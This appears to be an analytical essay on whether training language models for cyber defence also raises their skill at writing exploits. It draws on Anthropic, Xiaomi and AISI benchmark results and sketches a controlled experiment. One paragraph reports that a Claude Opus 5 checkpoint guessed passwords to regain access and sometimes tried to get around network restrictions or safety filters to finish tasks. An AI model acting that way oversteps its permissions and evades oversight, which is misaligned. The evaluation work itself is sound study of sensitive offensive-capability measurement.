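From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the coding score rose by almost 11 points while three of the four security scores barely moved. Cybench is less informative than CyberGym here, because a model that scores 96% has almost no room to improve. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 is about 45% of the way from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If it had closed the same share of the gap on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78% rather than 73%.

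The same calculation for full Firefox exploits gives about 33%, compared with the actual 1.2%. Despite its size, this gap is weaker evidence, because success at long, multi-step tasks tends to rise late and suddenly, and Opus 4.7 may not have reached that point. If Anthropic again made 250 attempts, the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is one exploit.

The model had twice as many partial successes in Firefox as its predecessor, so whatever Anthropic did, it didn't stop the model from getting further into an exploit. One possible explanation is that general progress kept improving the skills that exploitation shares with debugging, but the model still lacked the skill to finish an exploit.

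The reduction appears to have done little harm to coding. Opus 4.7 gained on SWE-bench Pro, and thezvi notes that it is almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's index of general capability. A large loss of general skill would probably have put it below the line, but a smaller one is possible, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what the model would have scored without the reduction.

The reduction may have hurt defenders more than programmers. CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger known flaws, which maintainers also need to do, and Opus 4.7 did no better on it than Opus 4.6. If the reduction caused this, it held back a defensive skill along with an offensive one, as the shared-understanding view would predict. The trade-off may not be inevitable, though. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, that later model finds flaws about as well as Claude Mythos 5 but exploits far fewer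 of them.

In addition to the reduction, Anthropic added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and it lets security professionals apply to use the model for legitimate work. These safeguards control who can use the model's hacking skill but don't change how much skill it has.

Opus 4.7 is therefore some evidence that a developer can hold down a model's security skill while its coding improves. The evidence is limited because Anthropic hasn't published a version trained without the reduction. Opus 4.7 might have scored similarly anyway, because it was a modest update to a model that was already weak at exploitation.

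### What controlled studies have measured

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model on defence and a matched copy on attack, then tested both copies on both skills. Several studies come close, but each is missing a different part of this design.

| Study | Security training | Compared with | Test of exploit-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Patching | The same model trained on an equal amount of general terminal work | No |
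| Lbath and colleagues | Patching | The same model before training | No |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Triggering known bugs, as a small part of general training | The previous version | Yes |
| Dahiya and colleagues | Attack in one copy, defence in the other | Leading general models | Each copy mainly on its own job |

Luo and colleagues, who have the best control group, found that training a model to patch flaws improved its patching much more than training it on general terminal work did. The patching practice also improved skills it didn't target. On Terminal-Bench, the model solved four more security tasks than before, three more debugging tasks and two more tasks on training AI models. A version trained only on flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go went from fixing no flaws in C to fixing six.

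If practice at patching helps with such different work, it would be surprising if it didn't also help with exploits. But none of the three tests Luo and colleagues used directly measures exploit-writing. They could have measured the effect of patching practice on it by running their existing models on one more test.

Lbath and colleagues looked more closely at what their models learned. They trained three sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, on successful repairs by two "teacher" models. Scores on SEC-bench, a test of patching real C and C++ programs, rose by between 3.3 and 14.7 points. The researchers then split each score into two parts:

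score = c × q_v + (1 − c) × q_u.

Here *c* is the share of tasks in which the model edited the code and then checked its work, q_v is its success rate on those tasks, and q_u is its success rate on the rest.

In the medium-sized model, *c* rose from 20.7% to 82.7% while q_v stayed flat, so the model learned to check its work more often but did no better on the tasks it checked. The habit of checking should help with almost any task, including writing exploits. The largest model already checked nearly every task, so its improvement came mostly from q_v, which rose by 10.1 points. That improvement in judging patches might carry over less readily to exploits.

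How much defensive training helps an attacker could therefore depend on the starting model. A model with poor working habits would gain general skill, while one that already works carefully would gain skill more specific to patching. This is a prediction from the patching results, because Lbath and colleagues didn't measure exploitation.

*MiMo-V2.6* includes exploitation tests. Security tasks made up about 4% of the reinforcement learning, or roughly 1,000 of the 25,000 attempts in each training step, while coding made up 68%. The security task that Xiaomi describes is triggering a known bug.

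| Test | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex flaws) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

Exploit scores rose a lot between the two Pro versions, although the training Xiaomi describes went only as far as triggering a crash. We would expect this if learning to trigger crashes also helped the model write exploits. But the coding score nearly quadrupled too, and Xiaomi changed many other things between versions, so general progress could have produced the same result.

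The comparison between Flash and Pro is more revealing. Both went through the same kind of training, and they are almost equal at triggering and fairly close in coding. Yet Pro scored three times as high on ExploitGym and nearly twice as high on ExploitBench. Being able to trigger flaws clearly didn't guarantee skill at exploiting them. Something else made the difference, possibly Pro's greater size. (Xiaomi corrected faults in CyberGym before using it, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of other companies.)

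Dahiya and colleagues had two matched models, one trained for defence and one for attack, but their main results cover each model only on the task it was trained for. The defence model wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe functions, fewer than any general model they tested, and they used the attack model in their tests of web applications. They could have run an almost ideal test of how much attack skill the defence model had picked up by turning off its refusals and asking it to exploit the same web applications.

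There is just as little evidence on whether training for attack also trains for defence. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero trained models on capture-the-flag exercises and reported gains on the same kind of exercise. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to find flaws and to exploit them, so its results can't show whether training in one skill improved the other.

It is hard to tell whether training for defence also trains for attack, partly because few tests measure both skills. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, singles out BountyBench because it scores detecting, exploiting and patching as separate tasks, and calls such designs "still uncommon".

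### An experiment with four versions of one model

Researchers could settle much of this by training four copies of the same open-weight model, each on two blocks of tasks of equal size. The first block would contain either defensive or ordinary coding tasks, and the second either offensive or ordinary coding tasks, with one copy for each combination. Every copy would then get the same total amount of training, and the copy trained on both defence and attack would get a full block of each.

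The scores in this table are invented, to show what each view predicts for a test of exploit-writing.

| Version | Block A | Block B | Score if the skills are mostly separate | Score if they are mostly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security data | Coding | Coding | 10 | 10 |
| Defensive only | Defensive | Coding | 12 | 24 |
| Offensive only | Coding | Offensive | 30 | 30 |
| Both | Defensive | Offensive | 32 | 36 |

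Let E(d, o) be the exploit score, where *d* is 1 if the model had defensive training and *o* is 1 if it had offensive training. The transfer from defence to attack is

E(1, 0) − E(0, 0).

Dividing this by E(0, 1) − E(0, 0), the gain from offensive training, gives the fraction of that gain a model gets from defensive training instead. In the table, the fraction is 10% if the skills are mostly separate and 70% if they are mostly shared. The same comparison on a patching test, with the roles reversed, would measure transfer from attack to defence.

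The version trained on both answers a question that matters for open-weight models. Someone could download a defensive model and add offensive training. If

[E(1, 1) − E(1, 0)] − [E(0, 1) − E(0, 0)]

is positive, defensive training has made the later offensive training more effective. A defensive model could then look harmless in tests and still be a better starting point for an attacker.

Researchers would have to decide whether triggering tasks count as defensive, as Lbath and colleagues treat them, or offensive, as Xiaomi does. The simplest solution is to train the defensive version twice, once with these tasks and once without. Comparing the two would show whether Lbath and colleagues are right to draw the line between defence and attack at the crash.

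All four versions should try to detect, trigger, patch and exploit the same flaws. The flaws should be newer than the models, because Luo and colleagues found that nearly all of the ten models they tested did worse on flaws published after the model's release. Researchers also need to record refusals separately.

Patching skill needs to be measured with a hard test. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench with a budget of $5 per task. It notes that remembered fixes and incomplete patches may account for some of this. All four versions of a strong model could get similar scores on a test that easy.

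Exploitation tests may be too hard to show the effect of training, because a small model may score zero however it was trained. MiMo-V2.5 Pro scored 0.2 on ExploitGym but 16.6 on ExploitBench, which gives credit for reaching intermediate stages. A test with partial credit could show a difference between versions of a model long before any of them wrote a complete exploit.

The test also has to be large enough. If two versions each succeed on a proportion *p* of *n* separate tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is about

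√(2p(1 − p) / n).

If two versions of a model each have a 10% chance of solving a task, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 9.5 percentage points on 20 tasks, the number compared in *CyberBinGym*, and 1.4 points on the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Training is also partly random, so researchers should train each version several times.

The amount of training matters too. One of Lbath and colleagues' models did worse than its untrained starting point after 220 examples, and clearly better after 880. An experiment with too little defensive data could therefore show no transfer because the model hadn't learned much defence. Repeating the experiment with models of different sizes would show whether transfer grows as models get stronger, as the gap between Flash and Pro suggests it might.

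Half of the experiment nearly exists already. Luo and colleagues have one copy of a model trained on patching and another trained on general tasks, and they describe an open release of their data for research use. Testing those two copies on exploit-writing would give a first estimate of E(1, 0) − E(0, 0) without anyone training a model to attack. The two versions with offensive training carry more risk, so researchers could keep them in a closed test network and withhold their weights.

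## What the comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows

Nobody has published the four-version experiment on a leading model, but three of Anthropic's models form a rough natural experiment, in which similar subjects happen to get different treatment. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had also done with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. The third model is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and described as its strongest at hacking so far.

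Mythos 5 has a public version, Claude Fable 5. It has the same weights, but its filters send flagged security requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's results in coding and office work therefore apply to Mythos 5 too.

In the notation used earlier, the step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 estimates

C(g₂, 0) − C(g₁, 0),

the effect of general progress without security training. The step from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 is

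C(g₃, s) − C(g₂, 0).

If g₂ and g₃ are about equal, this second step is the effect of whatever security training Mythos 5 had, which could be none.

### What Anthropic left out of Opus 5

Anthropic wrote in the launch post for Opus 5 that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, which means it decided to keep them out. In the system card, it wrote that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, which would still be true if some had slipped in unnoticed. The card also says the model's cyber skill "likely" came from general improvements, while the launch post makes the same claim without "likely".

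Neither document defines a cyber task. Writing exploits must count, but a developer might classify fixing a known flaw or writing a secure login page as ordinary coding. The only source for the claim about Opus 4.8 is a clause in its successor's launch post. The claim doesn't appear in the training description or cyber section of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8.

Some incidental practice may also have remained. During Anthropic's internal use, an intermediate version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Monitoring detected other attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish a user's task in these cases. As with Mythos Preview, such shortcuts would be practice if training ever rewarded them.

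### What the tests ask of a model

OSS-Fuzz, a test that Anthropic named after the public project, is the only one of the three main tests that covers both finding and exploiting flaws. The model gets a fully patched program and an entry point, but no hint about where a flaw might be.

The version used here has about 830 entry points from 228 projects, all with inputs already known to cause a crash. Anthropic picked them as a harder subset, so the scores aren't comparable with those from its first test of Mythos Preview, which used 7,000 entry points. The five grades again start at a crash. The second is for writing outside the proper memory, and the third and fourth are for increasing control over where and what the program writes. The top grade, "full exploit", requires control over which instructions the program runs next, although Anthropic describes this as a path to a working exploit.

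The Firefox 147 test starts later in the process, with the crashes already supplied. The model has to pick a usable one and turn it into an exploit. It gets half marks for controlling a register, one of the small storage slots inside the processor.

Opus 5's high rate of partial success in Firefox shows that it can recognise a promising crash and take the first steps toward exploiting it. Anthropic took that rate as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but the test didn't measure this because the model was given the crashes.

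ExploitBench gives the model even more information about the flaw. For each of 41 old V8 flaws, the model gets a vulnerable build and the patch that fixed it. The model can earn up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The scoring program repeats each success with the memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an address that worked once.

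Each model made ten attempts per flaw, or 410 in all, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Half of the attempts used a mode called AutoNudge, in which the test program prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

Anthropic also ran nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. The challenges take place on simulated networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Irregular built the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private.

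| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147 | At least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147 | Full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench | Full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
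| CyScenarioBench | Challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The last column is the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, divided by the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. (The system card for Mythos 5 gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 61.5% on OSS-Fuzz. This seems to be a slip, because 61.5% is the failure rate in Opus 4.8's own card.)

### How much general progress can add

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, general progress alone added a great deal of offensive skill in two months. Opus 5 crashed about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8 did. It also wrote 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8.

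Most of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 in exploiting Firefox came from finishing exploits. Opus 4.8 reached at least the halfway stage 172 times and completed an exploit in 13% of those cases. Opus 5 reached it 218 times and completed an exploit in 60% of them. This fits the by-product view, under which the largest gains should come on tasks with many steps.

Opus 5's jump in hacking skill came with an unusually large jump in general ability. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. Opus 4.8 was on the long-term trend of Anthropic's index of general capability, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it.

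Model size is less of a concern here than in most comparisons, because Anthropic charges the same for both models, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The equal prices make a large difference in size less likely, though they don't prove the models are similar in size.

A more serious possibility is that Opus 4.8 was a low starting point. Anthropic had tried to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 is an upgrade of that model. If the reduction carried over to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic dropped it for Opus 5, some of the apparent progress would be suppressed skill returning. Opus 4.8 had already shown some recovery in Firefox, where full exploits rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8%. On OSS-Fuzz, though, Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 roughly equal.

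Opus 5 could also have gained security skill from training data written by other models. Anthropic trained it partly on such data and doesn't name the models that produced it. Opus 4.8's training also included data from other models, but Anthropic had fewer strong models to draw on then. By July, it had two Mythos models that wrote exploits well. Even if Anthropic removed every security example from their output, the remaining examples could have taught Opus 5 how those models plan, test and recover from errors. If so, C(g₂, 0) would include some skill that came from another model's security training.

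Opus 5 may also have relied on memory. Its knowledge runs to May 2026, and by then the fixes for the Firefox and V8 flaws were public. Remembering a fix would help little on ExploitBench, which supplies it anyway, but remembering a published exploit could help a lot. The V8 flaws go back as far as 2024, so Opus 4.8's training data probably covered many of them too, yet it managed only two full exploits. Anthropic's earlier account of ExploitBench quoted an assessment of one successful Mythos exploit, which said that no information about the technique was publicly available. This is a single case from another model, but it shows that success on this test doesn't always depend on recall.

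Memory helps least on OSS-Fuzz, where the programs are fully patched and the model gets no clues. The doubling there is therefore the best evidence of general progress, but it mostly measures skill at finding flaws. Full exploits on OSS-Fuzz rose only from 0 to 4, and two equally skilled models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The evidence for progress in exploitation comes mainly from Firefox and ExploitBench, where the gains are far too large to be chance but memory could have contributed to them.

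### The gap that remains

Mythos 5 still exploits flaws more often than Opus 5, and general ability, as Anthropic measures it, doesn't explain the difference. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 scored 160.7 on Anthropic's general index (95% interval 157.4 to 167.1) and Mythos 5 scored 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5), so the intervals mostly overlap. Opus 5 was also slightly ahead on an earlier version of the index in July.

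Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests. The intervals are wide enough that Mythos 5 could really be several points ahead. Opus 5's score also comes from fewer tests, 64 compared with 97 for Mythos 5.

However, a more specific comparison points the same way. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, another of Anthropic's internal tests, in which a model is given the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a real engineering problem. This task requires something close to the debugging skill that the by-product view treats as the basis of exploitation, so a shortage of that skill is unlikely to explain Opus 5's weaker exploits.

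#### Is the gap real?

The gap varies a lot between tests. On OSS-Fuzz, the count is 13 full exploits to 4, and two equally good models would split 17 successes at least that unevenly about 5% of the time. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 succeeded in 32% of attempts and Opus 5 in 24%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points. But each model tried the same 41 flaws ten times, so the result is weaker evidence about new flaws than attempts on 410 separate flaws would be.

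The largest difference is on the Firefox test. Mythos 5 reached the halfway stage 225 times and completed 98% of those exploits, compared with 60% for Opus 5. These attempts aren't independent either. When Anthropic first ran the test on Mythos Preview, nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, so much of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could come from how reliably each exploits very few bugs.

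The pattern appeared again in the next model, Mythos 5.1. It scored 162.0 on the general index, still well within Opus 5's interval, and Anthropic ran it on the same three tests.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 4 | 17 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 131 of 250 | 245 of 250 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 99 of 410 | 222 of 410 |

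The two models are again about equally good at causing crashes and far apart at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 probably shares much of its training with Mythos 5, so this is only a partial replication, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The apparent tie at finding flaws is less certain. Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each caused crashes in 76.7% to 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. These scores are so close that the test may have reached a practical ceiling, with the remaining targets too hard for any of the four models. If so, Mythos 5 might also be better than Opus 5 at finding flaws without scoring noticeably higher on OSS-Fuzz.

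Opus 5 also doesn't seem to have held back. Anthropic switched off its filters for these tests, but a model can still refuse or give up because of its own training, and Anthropic found Opus 5 less willing to cooperate with misuse than any other model it tested. Outright refusals can't explain much of its Firefox result, because it got at least halfway in 87% of attempts. Giving up early had little effect on its ExploitBench score, since urging it to continue raised its average only from 9.6 flags to 10.1. The same urging raised Mythos 5's average from 10.4 to 10.8, according to the Mythos 5 system card.

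#### Did Anthropic train the Mythos models on cyber tasks?

The obvious explanation for the gap is that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. In a review of the system card, the blogger thezvi similarly attributes Opus 5's weaker attack skill partly to Anthropic avoiding such training.

Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied such training in its main accounts of Mythos 5. The Anthropic launch post describes the model's hacking skill at length but doesn't mention how it arose. The post's phrase "did not explicitly train" refers to a biology test in which Mythos models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus. The system card's executive summary, training description and cyber section don't mention the origin of the hacking skill either.

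The same three parts of the Mythos 5.1 card contain no statement either way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the November model, lists scores and conditions of access but has nothing about cyber training.

Anthropic's failure to say whether it kept cyber tasks out of Mythos 5's training doesn't establish that it included them. Anthropic volunteered that it had kept them out for Opus 5, and it would have had a reason to mention doing the same for Mythos 5. But it may have seen no need to repeat itself, having written in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities.

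That April statement makes it harder to attribute the gap to explicit training. Mythos Preview already wrote full exploits in 70.8% of Firefox attempts and for 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, more than Opus 5 on both tests. If it did so without explicit training, a later Mythos model could also beat Opus 5 without it. Mythos Preview may still have had defensive training or a lot of incidental practice, and the effort to keep cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training may have removed both. In that case, the gap would partly come from training that nobody at Anthropic regarded as training for attack.

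#### Model size

The strongest rival explanation is that Mythos 5 is a bigger model. Anthropic charges twice as much for it as for Opus 5, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, attributes the higher price to the model's size. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, training data and methods as undisclosed.

A larger model could be better at exploits without scoring higher on a general index, where Opus 5 could make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. When the task was to speed up the training of a language model that engineers had already optimised, Opus 5 achieved a factor of 14.2 and Mythos 5 a factor of 8.4. Mythos 5 did better at building a compiler and at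 forecasting. Large differences on single tasks are evidently normal for these two models, although in exploitation they all favour Mythos 5.

In biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 the stronger model for long, independent biology research, and the launch post for Opus 5 doesn't attribute this to a difference in training. So Mythos 5 seems to have an advantage on some hard, open-ended work that the usual tests miss. If that advantage comes from the model's size, it could extend to exploiting security flaws. The two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 showed a similar split between triggering flaws and exploiting them.

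The gap therefore has at least two plausible causes: model size and leaving exploit practice out of Opus 5's training. The published results don't show how much each contributed. Either would also explain why Opus 5 catches up on crashes before it does on exploits.

### The UK AI Security Institute's contrary result

AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview", which differs from Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic reproduced AISI's findings word for word.

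| Range | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Finished in 8 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | Best attempt reached step 22 of 23; fewer steps on average | Best attempt reached step 21 of 23; more steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | Not finished; more steps on average | Not finished; fewer steps on average |

Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system.

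Neither model is clearly ahead. Two models that each had a 70% chance of finishing The Last Ones would differ by two or more successes in ten attempts each nearly half the time. AISI also tested early checkpoints of both models, and its results for Mythos Preview had shown that a later checkpoint can perform much better.

The ranges test a different part of hacking from Firefox or ExploitBench. AISI builds them around weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to find these weaknesses and combine them over many steps, but rarely has to write a new exploit for a browser engine. General skill at long tasks, which Opus 5 has plenty of, should be enough for much of this. If so, AISI's result is compatible with a gap between the models that is limited to writing exploits.

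Results on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks on networks, complicate that explanation. Mythos 5 completed 47% of the challenges and Opus 5 completed 34%. The monitoring on CyScenarioBench's networks responds to the attacker, while the monitoring on AISI's networks only records detections, so Mythos 5 may be better at working around a defence. CyScenarioBench has only nine challenges, so a few unusual ones could also account for much of the difference.

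AISI's finding matters more than the exploit scores for deciding whether leaving out cyber training makes a model safe. AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack a small, weakly defended company network once it has access, about as well as the Mythos models can. Anthropic didn't rely on leaving out the training either. It gave Opus 5 filters similar to Fable 5's, which block exploit writing and penetration testing for ordinary users but let the model look for flaws in source code.

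### Claude Opus 5.5 closes the gap

Claude Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, did not share its weakness in exploitation. Anthropic found that it matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On CVE Rediscovery, another security test, it scored 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 later beat Opus 5.5 on both tests, scoring 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery.

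This weakens the idea that only a Mythos-sized model can exploit flaws at that level, assuming Opus 5.5 is still smaller than Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, which suggests that Anthropic didn't simply build a much larger model.

The result's other implications depend on whether Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks. If it left them out again, general progress closed the whole gap in two months, and leaving out security training only delayed the skill. If it added them, the rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would fit the targeted-training view better, although Opus 5.5 also improved a great deal at coding and long tasks.

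## What outside evaluators can infer without being told

An outside evaluator can usually run a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 but can't see its training record. The evaluator has to infer from test results whether the model had cyber training, and different training histories can produce the same results.

### Giving models an equal chance

Outside evaluators can mistake the effect of allowing more attempts at a test for the effect of more training. When Anthropic replaced the $2 limit on CyberGym with 30 attempts per flaw, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised its score from 28.9% to 66.7%. Each attempt cost about $1.50, so most of the gain probably came from repetition rather than longer attempts.

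Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 17.9%, in Wang and colleagues' original tests. Sonnet 4.5 scored 11 points higher at the $2 limit. An evaluator who used its 30-attempt score instead would see a gain of almost 49 points and might credit Anthropic's security team with it, although 38 of those points came only from running the model more.

Evaluators can't correct for this with a formula. If every attempt had an independent 28.9% chance of success on every flaw, 30 attempts would reproduce

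1 − (1 − 0.289)^30,

or almost 100% of them. The real figure was 66.7%, so the flaws must differ greatly in difficulty, and a third of them defeated the model every time. The only reliable fix is to run the older model again with the same budget.

Other settings also affect scores. GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0% on CyberGym when Wang and colleagues switched its reasoning effort from minimal to high. OpenAI's o4-mini did badly partly because it kept asking the user for confirmation and then stopping. A later version that carried on without asking would seem to have gained security skill even if it had not.

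The research firm Lyptus measured a similar effect on the length of task a model can handle, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that the length doubles every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens had about the same effect as ten months of progress.

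A low token budget can also hide a skill completely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI's tests of task length allow 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit would have stopped a typical Zero Energy run about 3% of the way through.

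Testing both models at several budgets makes the comparison fair. If the performance gap closes as the budget grows, the better model mainly needs fewer attempts. If the gap stays open, the better model can probably do something the other can't. Security training could produce either pattern, so neither one shows where the skill came from.

### Comparing cyber gains with general progress

Once the effort is equal, an evaluator can check whether a model's cyber skill rose more than its general ability did. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores over time. A jump in general ability would also put a model ahead of that trend, so the estimate doesn't show whether cyber skill rose more.

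Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a more suitable method. (ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.) It predicts a model's score on a test as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. To get a cyber index, Epoch AI keeps *D* and α fixed and finds the value of *C* that best fits the model's scores on cyber tests alone. A model with a cyber index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on cyber tests as a typical model with a general index of 160.

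A cyber index well above a model's general index would suggest targeted training, but similar gaps are common in other subjects. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better at software engineering than their general index would predict. If hacking depends mostly on coding skill, Claude models should do unusually well at it even without security training.

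The method also can't detect a gradual change across the whole industry. Epoch AI scales its subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can show a sudden jump but not a long-term difference in pace.

#### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator has general index scores and cyber scores (out of 100) for many earlier models, and finds that they roughly follow the line

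predicted cyber score = 40 + 2 × (general index − 150).

A new model has a general index of 160, so its predicted cyber score is 60. Its actual score is 78, which leaves 18 points unexplained.

Four things make this remainder uncertain. Earlier models typically missed the line by 5 points for no known reason. The new model's general index has a standard error of 2, which becomes 4 in the prediction because the line multiplies it by 2. The cyber score has a standard error of 3, and the position of the line has one of 2. If these errors are independent, the total is

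√(5² + 4² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 7.3.

The 95% interval for the remainder is then about 18 ± 14, or 4 to 32 points. Real indexes are at least this uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 on Anthropic's general index is nearly ten points wide.

The evaluator can be fairly confident that something other than chance raised the cyber score. But at least two training histories would explain it:

| Contribution to the cyber score | History A | History B |
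|---|---|---|
| General ability, as the index measures it | 60 | 60 |
| Practice on security tasks | 16 | 0 |
| Extra practice at debugging large C programs | 0 | 13 |
| Ordinary variation between models | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 78 | 78 |

In History B, the developer did no security training. It gave the model a lot of practice at debugging, which the general index barely measures, and the debugging skill carried over to hacking.

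The evaluator could try to tell the two histories apart by predicting the cyber score from a software index instead. Suppose this gives a prediction of 68. The remainder falls to 10 points, with an interval from −4 to 24 if the uncertainty is unchanged. That result favours History B, but only slightly. Security practice can also improve general coding, as it did in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so the software index might have risen under History A too.

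Even a remainder of zero wouldn't rule out security training. If security training grew along with general training in the earlier models, the line already includes its effect. A new model with the usual amount would then land on the line, and one with none would land below it. Evaluators can instead compare two models with nearly equal general scores, such as Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but the models may still differ in size and many other ways.

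### Comparing similar tasks with distant ones

Targeted training should help most on tests that resemble the training tasks. An evaluator can guess what those tasks were and compare the gain on similar tests with the gain on tests that need the same skill in another form. For example, a developer is more likely to have trained a model to trigger known flaws from OSS-Fuzz than to find design mistakes in a company's payment system.

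Ideally, an evaluator changes only the form of the task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this with ARC and HellaSwag, two question-answering tests. In the tests' usual form, a model's choice is the answer it rates as the most likely continuation. Models trained after November 2023 did no better in this form than older models with the same amount of pretraining. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models were well ahead. Memory of the questions couldn't explain this, since the questions hadn't changed. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice.

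A security version could put the same flaw in both a capture-the-flag exercise and an ordinary running service. If a model outperformed its predecessor only in the exercise, that would suggest that the improvement came from practice on such exercises.

Wang and colleagues tested three open models known to have been specialised for the coding test SWE-bench, and these scored at most 2.0% on CyberGym. Their skill seems to have stayed close to what they had practised. However, the comparison covered eleven models but not the ones these three were built from, so the specialised training may still have raised their CyberGym scores slightly from near zero.

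Without the training data, it's hard to know which tests are distant from the tasks the model trained on. A task that looks unusual to an evaluator may have been in the training set. Distant tasks are often harder too, so a model may gain less on them simply because it still fails most of them. And if the developer's security tasks were varied enough, the model would improve on everything, and evaluators would find no gap between near and distant tasks.

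#### METR's suspicion about Mythos 5.1

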